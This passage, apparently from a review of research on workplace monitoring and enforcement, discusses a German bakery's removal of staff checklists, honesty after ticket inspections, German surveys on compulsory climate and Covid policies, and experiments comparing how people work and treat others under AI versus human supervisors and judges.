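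Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, ran a rarer kind of experiment that removed monitoring. They worked with a German bakery chain with 145 shops and annual sales of over €100 million. Its staff filled in checklists about almost everything, from when the bread came out of the oven to whether they had smiled at customers. After surveying workers and managers, the researchers picked two lists that seemed to take a lot of time and do little good, the "operational checklist" and the "daily protocol". The firm dropped both in a random half of its shops.

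An earlier version of the study, by Friebel and colleagues (2025), sets out when this should pay. The firm's gain from removing a checklist is

$$c + \theta - m\,p\,k.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the time spent filling in the checklist, and $\theta$ is the harm it does indirectly, for example because staff take it as a sign of distrust. A firm that scraps the checklist gives up $mpk$, where $p$ is the probability that a problem occurs, $m$ is the chance that the checklist catches it, and $k$ is the cost of leaving it unsolved. If a checklist has a 50% chance of catching a €200 problem that arises one day in ten, it saves €10 a day on average. If $c$ and $\theta$ together come to €30 a day, the firm gains €20 a day by scrapping it. In a shop where the problem arises every other day, the same checklist saves €50 a day and is worth keeping.

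Sales rose by 2.7% in the shops that lost the checklists. Waste and theft did not increase, and undercover shoppers sent by the firm rated the service no worse. The gain was similar at busy and quiet times, which suggests that saved time was not the reason, since it should have raised sales most when the shops were busy. Staff also reported more trust and commitment in surveys. Friebel and colleagues conclude that most of the harm from the checklists came through $\theta$.

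The gains were uneven. Before the firm drew lots, its regional managers predicted whether removing the lists would help each of their shops, and said yes for about half. Sales rose by 5% in those shops and didn't rise in the others. When they said yes, the managers mentioned in about two-thirds of cases that the shop had few problems, and in about a third that the staff would enjoy being rid of the lists. Friebel and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they tried to explain the difference using ordinary data such as team size or length of service, so the managers knew something about their shops that those data didn't contain.

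Reactions also differed among employees within shops. Store managers, who did much of the form-filling, became far less likely to quit. Unskilled workers without vocational training became more likely to quit, perhaps because the lists had told them what to do. Overall, departures did not change. After the experiment, the firm abolished the operational checklist everywhere because staff found it demeaning, but brought back the daily protocol, which helped shifts coordinate.

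This is encouraging evidence that the harm from workplace control can be reversed. Staff who had worked with two of the checklists did better after the firm removed them, whereas the parents in Haifa did not become punctual again when the fine ended. But part of the improvement may have come from gratitude to the firm for removing the checklists, which Burdin and colleagues also saw in their agents. That gratitude could fade as staff get used to the change. The shops also kept their other checklists, so the results don't show how people work with no monitoring.

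Software that recorded the same information automatically would save staff the time $c$ but would not necessarily reduce $\theta$. A firm that counted only the hours saved could easily overlook $\theta$.

Psychologists have produced a much larger literature on monitoring at work, which Ravid and colleagues reviewed in 2023. Friebel and colleagues point out that most of it looks at correlations between monitoring and what workers report in surveys. These correlations help show how monitored workers feel, but they are weak evidence of what monitoring does to motivation. If monitored workers report more stress, the monitoring may be causing it, or firms may be more inclined to monitor jobs that are already stressful.

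### Honesty after a ticket inspection

To find out whether enforcement affects people's honesty towards anyone but the enforcer, researchers have to observe how they deal with someone uninvolved in the enforcement. In *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2021) observed passengers this way on buses and trams in Lyon, France, where people have to validate a ticket or pass each time they board.

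A research assistant recorded whether each of the first few passengers to board validated a ticket. Inspectors then checked everyone on some journeys and never appeared on others. When one of these passengers got off, an actor followed, pretended to pick up a €5 note just behind them, and asked whether they had dropped it, which gave them a chance to claim money that wasn't theirs.

| Share who took the note | No inspection | After an inspection |
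|---|---|---|
| Passengers who had validated a ticket | 32% | 51% |
| Passengers who had not | 53% | 67% |

Honesty fell at least as much among passengers with valid tickets, who had paid no fine, as among fare-dodgers, so a wish to make up for a fine cannot fully explain why people took the money. Revenge on the transport company cannot explain it either, because the note seemed to belong to an unknown passer-by. The effect was stronger when the team of inspectors was larger, especially among passengers with tickets. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that a large team makes people think cheating is common, so they feel less bound to be honest themselves. This is close to what Sliwka's model predicts for conformists who meet tight controls, except that here the effect carried over from paying fares to a different kind of honesty.

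The transport company decided where to inspect, so this was not a true experiment. Inspections were more frequent in central Lyon and in the early afternoon, so inspected passengers may have differed from the others. Controlling for time, place, line and passengers' visible characteristics reduces the estimated effect on ticket-holders only from 19 percentage points to 15, which suggests that such differences explain little of it. Galeotti and colleagues also do not rule out that being inspected put people in a bad mood.

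All of these passengers used a network with ticket inspections, and the study compares those who had just been through an inspection with those who had not. It therefore measures the effect of seeing enforcement, which a camera that checks tickets unnoticed might not have. The actor also approached people moments after they left the vehicle. Inspectors in Lyon check fewer than 2% of boardings, so if the effect wears off within an hour, the average passenger would rarely experience it.

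## Surveys on enforced rules and on AI supervision

Researchers can use a survey to ask the same people about many rules, including ones that no government has introduced, whereas a field experiment can usually test only one rule, and someone has to be willing to impose it. Schmelz and Bowles did this in April 2022, in the survey of 3,306 Germans that linked control aversion to a feeling of lost freedom.

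The survey covered ten policies. Five concerned the climate: heating the living room to no more than 21°C, eating less meat, keeping cars out of city centres, giving up short-haul flights and avoiding products with a large carbon footprint. The other five concerned Covid: using a contact-tracing app, getting vaccinated, limiting contacts, limiting travel and wearing a mask. Respondents rated how far they agreed with doing each one themselves, from 0 ("not agree at all") to 4 ("fully agree"). They rated each policy twice, once supposing the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and once supposing the government made it compulsory and checked that people complied.

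Schmelz and Bowles asked whether people would be "okay with" doing what the policy required, and they count a lower rating under enforcement as crowding out. This is different from asking whether people support the policy. A driver may back a ban on cars in the city centre because it will get rid of everyone else's, and still be unhappy about leaving his own at home. It is also different from asking whether people would obey. Most Germans would presumably say they would obey a law, but we would not learn their reasons from that answer.

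On heating, 63% of respondents agreed with a voluntary limit (a rating of 3 or 4), but only 25% agreed with a compulsory one. The share who did not agree at all was 11% for the voluntary limit and 43% for the compulsory one. About 55% rated the compulsory limit lower than the voluntary one, 6% rated it higher, and the rest rated both the same. The split for meat was almost identical. Across the ten policies, the share of respondents who reacted negatively to enforcement ranged from about a third to just over half, and the share who reacted positively ranged from 6% to about a fifth.

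To compare policies, Schmelz and Bowles calculated an average "cost of control". If person $i$ gives a rating of $v_i$ when the policy is voluntary and $e_i$ when it is compulsory, the cost among $n$ people is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i - e_i).$$

Someone who goes from 4 to 1 adds 3 to the sum, and someone who goes from 2 to 3 subtracts 1. The resulting measure was 52% higher for the climate policies than for the Covid ones (95% confidence interval 40% to 65%). One possible reason is that a government can present masks and vaccines as a way to regain other freedoms, such as travel, which is harder to do with a limit on heating.

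The rating scale exaggerates the imbalance between negative and positive reactions. On heating, 43% already agreed fully with a voluntary limit and so couldn't rate an enforced one higher, while only 11% gave the voluntary limit the lowest rating and so couldn't rate an enforced one lower. But this can't explain why overall agreement fell from 63% to 25%. Showing respondents both versions of each question doesn't seem to have affected the results much either, because the researchers got similar results in an earlier Covid survey where separate groups each saw only one version.

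Some people may not have answered the question as intended. A man who already keeps his living room at 20°C may answer 0 to a compulsory limit as a protest against it. Even someone who sincerely answers 0 is reporting how he feels about complying while the law is in force. His answer doesn't show that he would heat his home more if the government repealed the law.

### Who minds enforcement less

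For most of the policies, people who believed the measure worked were less averse to enforcement. Among those who strongly believed in masks or travel limits, average agreement was higher when the measure was compulsory, so enforcement crowded motivation in. The same was true of people who said that compulsory masks or travel limits would not restrict their freedom at all. For every policy, fewer than half of respondents felt that compulsion would restrict their freedom, from 25% for short-haul flights to 48% for meat.

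The exceptions were meat and heating, where people who believed in the measure, trusted public institutions or worried about the climate were just as averse to enforcement as everyone else. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that people react emotionally to rules about their bodies and personal space, without weighing the benefits.

These links don't show that a government could make enforcement more acceptable by persuading people that a rule works. Schmelz and Bowles give the example of a keen driver who worries about the climate but hates the idea of a car ban. Believing that such bans achieve nothing would make him more comfortable, so his dislike may cause the belief. Similarly, someone who objects to a rule for other reasons may say that it restricts his freedom because that sounds more respectable. Schmelz and Bowles also tried presenting a smaller carbon footprint as a shared moral duty,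 but this had virtually no effect on the answers.

Respondents who described themselves as more altruistic agreed more with voluntary policies and reacted worse to enforcement. This resembles the experiments in which the most generous agents and the hardest-working employees cut back most when they were controlled. But part of the survey pattern may come from the rating scale, because someone who rates a voluntary policy 0 cannot rate the compulsory version lower.

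### Comparing the answers with what people did

Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, reports the first wave of the Covid questions, which 4,799 Germans answered in April and May 2020. Enforcement made 40% of respondents agree less with using a contact-tracing app and 25% agree less with limiting travel. Other respondents agreed more with travel limits and masks when these were enforced, so average agreement with those two measures hardly changed. People who trusted the government minded enforcement less, while those who trusted their fellow citizens minded it more, perhaps because they thought it showed that the government didn't trust citizens.

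Germany launched its contact-tracing app in June 2020 and left its use voluntary. Within six weeks, downloads equalled about 37% of the phones that could run it, close to the 36% of survey respondents who had said they fully agreed to use it if it was voluntary. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) reports a similar match for vaccines. In May 2021, 73% of respondents either agreed to voluntary vaccination or had already had two doses. By late July, 73% of German adults had had at least one dose, and the pace of vaccination then fell sharply.

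These matches are less exact than they look. For the app, Schmelz counted only ratings of 4. Counting ratings of 3 as well, as Schmelz and Bowles did for vaccines, would have produced a forecast of 51%, well above the actual figure. More importantly, both the app and the vaccines were voluntary at the time, so the matches support only respondents' answers about voluntary measures. Their answers about compulsory measures are harder to check, because people can dislike a rule and still follow it.

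Repeated surveys show that people's dislike of compulsion was more than doubt about the vaccine. In *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, Schmelz and Bowles (2021) surveyed the same 2,653 people in spring and autumn 2020. Full agreement with compulsory vaccination fell from 44% to 28%, while agreement with voluntary vaccination hardly changed. Daily infections rose about fifteenfold over the same period, which one might expect to make compulsion more popular. People whose trust in public institutions had fallen were more likely to turn against compulsory vaccination. Lasting differences in personality or upbringing can't explain this link, because it compares people with their own earlier answers, but an event between the two surveys could have affected both trust and agreement.

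By May 2021, 2,018 people had answered the survey three times. Only 3.3% had opposed voluntary vaccination every time, but 16.5% had opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three-quarters of that 16.5% had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily at least once. To check whether careless answers could have produced this difference, Schmelz and Bowles calculated how many people would be firm opponents if nobody changed their mind and some answers were random. The results were about 6% for voluntary vaccination and 30% for compulsory vaccination, so the large difference remained.

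### What happened under real pressure

When governments actually pressured people to get vaccinated, more of them usually did. In 2021, France, Germany and Italy introduced Covid certificates, which made everyday life harder for the unvaccinated. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* estimates that by the end of the year the certificates had raised the share of people with at least one dose by 13.0 percentage points in France, 9.7 in Italy and 6.2 in Germany, compared with a model of what would have happened without them. The review *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* reports that studies of actual vaccinations found positive effects more consistently than studies of stated intentions.

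Outright mandates had less consistent effects. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* analysed eight countries and found that daily vaccinations steadily declined after Austria introduced a mandate, while Italy saw a delayed or temporary rise. Austria's decline may have happened because most willing people had already had their doses, rather than because of resentment.

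Higher uptake is consistent with Schmelz and Bowles, who asked about attitudes and did not predict that people would refuse. But it shows that agreement can fall sharply without compliance falling as much. The more important question for norm-following motivation is whether people pressured to have one vaccine were less willing to have the next one voluntarily. One comparison of American states found lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines in states that had mandated Covid vaccination than in states that had banned such requirements. Fitzgerald (2024) disputes this finding in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*. The finding reverses if the analysis leaves out one control variable. In any case, states with mandates differ from other states in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about what the mandates caused.

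The climate answers have not been tested against behaviour in the same way, and people may have overstated their goodwill, as they did in the unpaid choices in Jena. It is easy to agree to a cooler living room, but keeping it cool means some discomfort every winter evening, and hardly anyone else will know whether they do it, so many of the 63% might turn the heating up. The forecasts for the app and the vaccines were accurate, but this doubt remains because downloading an app or having an injection takes little time.

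The survey was a better guide to politics. In 2023, Germany passed a law that effectively banned new gas heating systems, with exemptions and subsidies. Opponents called it the "heating hammer", and far-right parties campaigned against it. The climate economist Gernot Wagner, quoted in Mother Jones (2026), blames the fall of the governing coalition on the perception that it was banning gas. Even if he is right, people were reacting against a policy and the politicians behind it, and may have remained just as willing to save energy at home. Resentment of a rule can also fade. Schmelz and Bowles themselves point to seat belt laws and smoking restrictions as mandates that succeeded.

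### Imagined AI supervision in a Dutch factory

The German respondents were told that the government would check, but not whether it would use people or software. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, compared the two in a vignette experiment, in which people read a short description of a situation and answer questions about it. The 2,172 people who took part in October and November 2025 belonged to a panel drawn at random from the Dutch population register.

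Participants first read about a 40-year-old man on a factory assembly line. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how satisfied he would be with his job, how meaningful he would find it and how useful to society he would think it was. They also suggested a fair wage. They then learned that the factory was introducing one of three new safety systems, chosen at random for each participant. In the first, trained supervisors walked around the factory looking for hazards such as tired workers and missing safety gear. In the second, an AI system looked for the same hazards using cameras and wearable devices such as helmets with sensors. The third combined the two, and the supervisors also reviewed the AI system's alerts. Participants then rated the job again and rated the safety system.

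The table shows how ratings of the two systems with AI differed from ratings of human supervisors alone. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary from person to person.

| Rating | AI only | AI and supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness of the job | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Usefulness to society | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
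| Respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Effectiveness for safety | −0.08 | +0.03 |

The effects on how people rated the job were small. Job satisfaction fell by 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. The effects on dignity and privacy were much larger. The differences in effectiveness were not statistically significant. Participants did not think the worker deserved higher pay for working under AI.

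These participants thought the software showed less respect for workers' dignity than a human supervisor did, which counts against the idea that software insults people less. Keeping human supervisors alongside the AI system did not help, although Nikolova had expected it to.

However, only the two versions with AI included cameras and wearable sensors, so the groups read about different equipment as well as different supervisors. A helmet that tracks how tired someone is may seem intrusive whether a human or a computer reads the data, which could explain why the two systems with AI got nearly the same ratings. A fairer test of AI would include a version in which human supervisors monitored the same camera footage and sensor readings.

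There is also some doubt about the job ratings. The plan that Milanova and Nikolova registered before collecting data, *Impact of AI-driven Safety Systems on Worker Well-being* (2025), treated usefulness to society as a placebo, an outcome that the safety system was not supposed to affect. Yet this rating fell almost as much as meaningfulness did. Nikolova suggests that participants did not clearly distinguish the two. They may instead have disliked the AI system and marked down everything about the job, in which case the fall in meaningfulness is little evidence of an effect on meaning in particular.

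People may also mind AI less in practice than when they imagine it. Nikolova cites a study of German workers in which working with AI lowered job satisfaction by about 0.05 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the AI-only system in the vignette. That study covered other uses of AI in earlier years, so the comparison is rough. All the Dutch participants were guessing how somebody else would feel. Only about half of them had jobs, although those with jobs answered much like those without.

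Participants were not asked whether the man on the assembly line would still wear his ear protection out of the cameras' sight, or tell a colleague to wear his. The safety system they read about gave warnings and advice but imposed no penalties, and the company promised to use the data only for safety.

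## Experiments comparing AI and human control of people's work

In a few recent experiments, participants did real tasks under the control of a person or software, instead of imagining a factory as people did in the Dutch survey, and researchers recorded what they produced. The results conflict, partly because the control took different forms. A monitor watched some participants work, some had to reach a minimum, and others wrote texts for a judge to grade.

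### Watched by an AI

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) provides the main early evidence that people resist software more than a human supervisor. In two of its four studies, American students met in groups on Zoom to think up themes for an amusement park. Some groups heard that a research assistant was monitoring and evaluating them, and others heard that an AI was. After three minutes, every group got the same message saying that they weren't coming up with enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to invent attractions for the park.

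| | Monitored by "AI" | Monitored by an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 157 students: ideas per student | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| 157 students: share who criticised the monitoring | 31% | 7% |
| 117 students: ideas per student | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 117 students: share who criticised the monitoring | 12% | 0% |

In the larger experiment, the assistant delivered the message in person, while the AI's message appeared as text. In the smaller one, both messages were text, and the gap in the number of ideas was smaller but still present. Students in that experiment also felt less autonomous under the AI. This feeling statistically explained why they criticized more, but not why they produced fewer ideas, so there is little sign that they held ideas back to regain a sense of control. Schlund and Zitek suggest that an AI monitor may make people uneasy or distract them.

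No AI took part in either experiment. The monitor was a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed", and its complaint came after three minutes regardless of how many ideas a group had produced. Some students fairly objected that the AI was inaccurate. They may have been reacting to the inaccuracy as much as to being judged by a machine, although the human assistant's complaint was just as groundless and fewer students minded it.

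Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had argued the opposite, that tracking feels less unpleasant when no human is watching. In their vignette studies, people accepted tracking more readily from technology alone and saw human tracking as more controlling. Schlund and Zitek's largest study, in which 814 people imagined working in telephone sales, suggests that both findings could be right, depending on the purpose of the tracking. When the employer analysed calls to evaluate staff, participants expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person (2.5 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale). When the employer did it to help staff improve, the difference disappeared. Cognitive evaluation theory similarly predicts that a check does less harm when people take it as information. But this offers little help with enforcement, because people won't see a camera that leads to fines as coaching.

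Schlund and Zitek think people feel constrained because they expect software to misread what they do. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) similarly argue, in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, that whether people who do small jobs online comply or resist depends partly on whether the software seems to judge them out of context.

### Minimums and bonus thresholds

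A principal-agent game allows a closer comparison because either a person or a program can impose the same rule. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, analysed 244 pairs of participants in Vienna, nearly all students. Agents had 90 seconds per round to drag up to 50 sliders to their midpoints, and each correct slider earned 12 points for the agent and 12 for the principal. Agents under control earned nothing for a round unless they reached a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 correct sliders, depending on their group.

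In some pairs, the principal decided before each of five rounds whether to impose the minimum. In the others, an algorithm decided for the principal. The algorithm was a coin toss, though participants didn't know that.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's preregistered test of the first round showed no effect of control by either a human or the algorithm. Over all five rounds, agents with a human principal placed more sliders when controlled than when left free, while control by the algorithm made no difference. The gap between these two effects just missed significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.058).

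Controlled agents performed equally well under human principals and the algorithm. The gap came from free agents, who did less for a human principal than under the algorithm (p = 0.055). We could describe this as human control getting people to work or as human leniency letting them slack, but neither description fits the experiment by Burdin and colleagues, in which free agents were most generous when the principal had chosen to trust them. Human principals also decided when to impose the minimum, so the rounds with and without it may have differed in other ways. The coin toss is the fairer test of control, and it showed no effect on output.

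The game was not well suited to detecting lost goodwill, because agents earned money from each slider and so had a reason to keep working even if they resented the principal. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, by contrast, every point an agent gave came out of the agent's own earnings.

Agents then played a trust game with the same partner, which gave them more room to show resentment. They received 100 points and could send any number of them to the principal. Agents who had been controlled were less likely to send anything, though the average amount did not fall significantly. Among controlled agents, whether the principal or the algorithm had imposed the minimum made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with the theory that control hurts by signalling distrust, because a principal paired with the algorithm had no say in whether to impose a minimum. Perhaps agents blamed the principal anyway,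 since the algorithm was acting for him. Firms may therefore not avoid their staff's resentment by having software impose the controls.

Agents' self-reports fit the distrust theory much better. On a five-point scale, agents with a human principal rated their motivation 4.0 when free and 3.4 when controlled, while those with the algorithm rated it 3.8 in both cases. Yet only human control was associated with higher output. As in the hypothetical games in Jena, people's reported motivation was a poor predictor of what they did.

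Software also differs from a manager in that somebody has to set its rules in advance. Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, isolated this difference in an online version of Falk and Kosfeld's game with 254 workers and as many managers. Workers again had 120 points to share, but they also got a bonus of another 120 from the experimenter if their gift reached a threshold. The manager set that threshold either after seeing the gift or beforehand, like someone configuring a program. Strobel calls the process with the advance threshold automated, but a human chose the threshold in both. Each worker decided how much to give under each process.

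| When the manager set the threshold | Average gift | Threshold workers expected |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the gift | 61.7 | 56.6 |
| In advance ("automated") | 51.0 | 45.9 |

Workers gave about 11 points less under the automated process, and they also expected its threshold to be about 11 points lower. In fact, the thresholds managers set did not differ significantly. Workers rated the two processes about equally fair, and it made no significant difference whether the manager or a random draw had picked the process. The simplest explanation is that workers aimed for the threshold they expected, which does not require any loss of motivation. However, Strobel asked about expectations only after workers had chosen their gifts, so some may have based their answers on what they had given.

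### Writing for an AI judge

In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. They told some volunteers that a group of people would evaluate the message and others that an AI would. Some could also earn up to a dollar depending on their score, plus $10 if their message was among the 20 best, while the rest received nothing extra. The researchers timed the volunteers' writing without telling them.

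Across all volunteers, the AI judge reduced writing time by about 24 seconds with pay and 7 seconds without, from averages of around five minutes. Neither reduction is statistically significant by the usual standard. The results change when Abel and colleagues group the volunteers by how much priority they had said the government should give to food shortages. The table shows the difference in writing time between volunteers with an AI judge and those with human judges.

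| Volunteers | Without pay | With pay |
|---|---|---|
| Less committed to the cause | −36 seconds | −40 seconds |
| More committed to the cause | +22 seconds | −10 seconds |

The less committed volunteers wrote for 12% to 14% less time under the AI judge. Both reductions were significant, but neither difference among the more committed volunteers was. Pay made people write for longer in general but did not reduce the effect of the AI judge.

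The researchers' *Pre-analysis Plan* lists message quality and donations as the primary measures of effort and motivation, and writing time as exploratory. The evidence on the primary measures is weaker than the evidence on writing time. Human raters scored the messages of less committed, unpaid volunteers 3.5 points lower out of 100 when an AI was the judge, but there was no such fall among paid volunteers. Volunteers with an AI judge also donated 4.5% to 6% less of their bonus to the food bank, a difference that could easily be chance.

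Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found that people wrote more when they knew an AI would grade their writing. The researchers paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, with an extra dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. About half knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the rest knew that a human would. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption, whichever judge the writer had expected.

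| | Expected an AI judge | Expected a human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Graduate students' grade (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Almog and colleagues conclude that an AI judge gets people to write longer captions that are worse for their length. The graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for the AI, giving them 0.10 points more. But the students gave about one point more for every extra 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters in these captions should have earned about 0.22 points. An employer who doesn't mind longer captions would have lost nothing by the students' standards, though ChatGPT gave these captions lower grades even before any adjustment for length.

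The pasting is more relevant to norms. Almog and colleagues treat it as a sign that people took text from elsewhere, often from a chatbot. Nobody had forbidden this, but many people would expect a human reader to disapprove of it. The evidence is weaker than the total of 4,160 captions might suggest, because roughly three-quarters of the pasting came from 26 participants who pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. If one group had about ten more people who always pasted, that alone could produce the whole gap between the groups. Participants who wrote their own captions spent as long on each one for the AI as for a human.

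### Lost motivation or doubt about the judge

Someone who works less for an AI judge may have lost motivation, or may have decided that careful work is wasted on a judge who can't recognise it. A small model separates the two. Suppose a worker's effort is

$$e = m + q\,r,$$

where $m$ is the effort the worker would make with no judge at all, $r$ is the extra effort a perfect judge would bring out, and $q$ is how well the worker thinks this judge can tell good work from bad, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

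A worker with $m = 60$ and $r = 40$ who thinks a human judge is quite good ($q = 0.9$) makes an effort of 96. Effort falls to 76 if the worker thinks much less of an AI judge ($q = 0.4$). It also falls to 76 if the worker trusts the AI as much as the human but its arrival cuts $m$ to 40. An employer can't tell these cases apart while the judging continues. Once it stops, effort falls to 60 if the worker only doubted the AI and to 40 if the worker lost motivation, and only the loss of motivation is crowding out.

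Abel and colleagues' volunteers rated the AI well below human judges at identifying effective messages, and somewhat below them for fairness. Abel and colleagues call doubt about the AI's effectiveness the primary mechanism behind the reduced effort, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the effect. Among less committed volunteers without pay, the AI judge cut writing time by 41 seconds in the version of the analysis they use for this question, and adjusting for how effective people thought the judge was reduces that to 31 seconds. This doubt explains more than perceived unfairness or lack of transparency does, but most of the effect remains unexplained, and Abel and colleagues infer that AI evaluation also lowers motivation.

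Two other patterns in their data suggest that doubt about the judge was not the main cause. Pay raises $r$, so a judge's incompetence should discourage paid volunteers more than unpaid ones, but the AI reduced writing time by almost the same amount in both groups. People who thought technology had mostly been good for society also had more faith in the AI judge than others did, so doubt should have discouraged them less. Yet among unpaid volunteers, they wrote for about 32 seconds less under the AI, while everyone else wrote for about 16 seconds more. This is one of many subgroup comparisons and could be a fluke.

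Abel and colleagues also told some unpaid volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic, relatable and moving messages, as a human might. This made them much more likely to say that anecdotes and emotional language would score well, but they still thought the AI was a poor judge and didn't spend longer writing.

A human judge is also someone to impress. Almog and colleagues asked participants how happy a high score from their judge made them, leaving aside the money, and those with a human judge gave higher answers than those with an AI judge (4.4 against 4.1 out of 5). In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people behave better when others will see it, and they may not count an AI judge as someone who sees. A writer who enjoys impressing a reader would do less for an AI, even if they trusted its accuracy and cared just as much about the work. This could also explain why more people pasted text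 when an AI was judging.

Abel and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge and Almog and colleagues used GPT-4o, both far behind current models. Doubt about AI judges should fade if people notice the improvement, but better grading would not give people a human audience for their work.

About a week later, Abel and colleagues told volunteers whether their message had scored above or below the median, then invited them to write a campaign slogan for no extra money. This came closest to testing how people behave without the judge. Overall, unpaid volunteers who had faced the AI spent about as long on the slogan as those who had faced human judges. Among those with below-median scores, the AI group spent 13 seconds less, or about a fifth less. Abel and colleagues describe that difference as significant, but by the standard error in their table, it falls just short of the usual threshold. So there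 is no good evidence that an AI judge did lasting harm to people's willingness to help, though writing one message and one slogan is a very mild test.

### The most committed people

In the experiments by Falk and Kosfeld and by Herz and Zihlmann, the people who did the most without being asked reacted worst to control. Abel and colleagues found the opposite, that the less committed volunteers cut back.

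The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Herz and Zihlmann compared workers under a cap with workers who had none. In the food bank experiment, all the volunteers expected an evaluation, and the only difference was whether a human or an AI would do it. If committed volunteers disliked human and AI evaluation equally, the experiment would show no effect on them.

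"Committed" also meant different things in the two studies. Herz and Zihlmann identified workers who put care into the task itself. Abel and colleagues identified people who cared about hunger, and who therefore want the message to raise money whatever they think of the judge. Similarly, a nurse who cares about patients may keep working hard under an irritating monitoring system, while a colleague who mainly takes pride in doing the job properly may not.

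The AI judge's effect differed clearly between less and more committed volunteers only when they were unpaid. Abel and colleagues report a significant difference with pay as well, but the coefficient they rely on compares paid volunteers who had an AI judge with unpaid volunteers who had human judges. Among paid volunteers alone, the AI's effect was 30 seconds larger for the less committed, and a rough calculation from the paper's figures suggests that this difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that dedicated paid staff won't mind an AI judge.

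### Lower pay and human oversight

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tried to fix several weaknesses of earlier experiments, including sham AI, unfamiliar tasks and evaluations with no effect on pay. They recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds while a visible manager watched. After each round, the manager rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player was paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly.

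Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed rules about how fast players should progress paid 18 cents, and an AI trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos paid 11 cents. Players felt treated less fairly and reported lower motivation under the AI that paid least. Dong and colleagues detected no fall in perceived fairness or motivation under the rule-based AI, although it paid about 40% less than the human managers.

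They conclude that people can accept worse treatment from a machine without losing motivation. The fairness result is reasonably convincing, because the estimated difference from human managers was almost exactly zero. The motivation result is less convincing, because the estimated fall under the rule-based AI was half as large as under the harsher one, but the margins of error overlap so much that the true effects could be the same.

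Players thought a human manager's rating was unfair if it was lower than their own view of their skill, and fair if it was higher. A rating from the rule-based AI made less difference to how fair the treatment seemed. Other researchers have also found that people react less strongly to AI managers. In an experiment by Corgnet that Strobel describes, workers tended to respond less badly to dismissal by an algorithm than by a human. Margalit and Raviv, whom Abel and colleagues cite, found that praise from an AI manager motivated people less than praise from a human one. Weaker reactions would reduce both the resentment that control causes and the encouragement that people get from recognition. The effects may extend beyond how people respond to the manager, since Granulo and colleagues found that people managed by algorithms also help their coworkers less.

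Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and this oversight may change how workers respond. *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) describes an economic experiment comparing human management, algorithmic management, and algorithmic management with a human overseer. The preliminary findings indicate that adding the overseer can improve decisions and increase workers' trust.

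Better decisions should help where people hold back because they doubt whoever is judging them. But Dong and colleagues also tested human managers who saw the rule-based AI's recommendation before giving a rating, and players' sense of fairness again depended on how the rating compared with their own view. When a human signs off on an AI's verdict, workers may have someone they trust more, but they may also resent that person if the verdict goes against them.

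## Experiments on how AI enforcement changes behaviour towards other people

Most norms are about how people treat one another, such as helping a colleague, telling the truth or paying a fair share, whereas how hard people work for an AI judge matters mainly to their employer. Some experiments have measured how people treat others when software takes over a person's role. In some of these, the software evaluates or penalises people. In others it is only a co-worker or a way of filing a report, and those experiments are useful mainly for showing what people stop doing when they are dealing with software instead of a human.

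### Helping colleagues

*Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) reports five pre-registered studies with 3,153 people. Workers were less motivated to help others when algorithms did management tasks than when humans did them.

*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024) reports the most concrete result, from a field experiment that paid about 1,000 gig workers to write slogans for a German van-rental company. The researchers randomly assigned either an algorithm or a person to guide and evaluate each worker. They then asked the workers for advice to help others write good slogans. Workers managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice than those managed by a person, and their advice was of lower quality, although their slogans were about as good.

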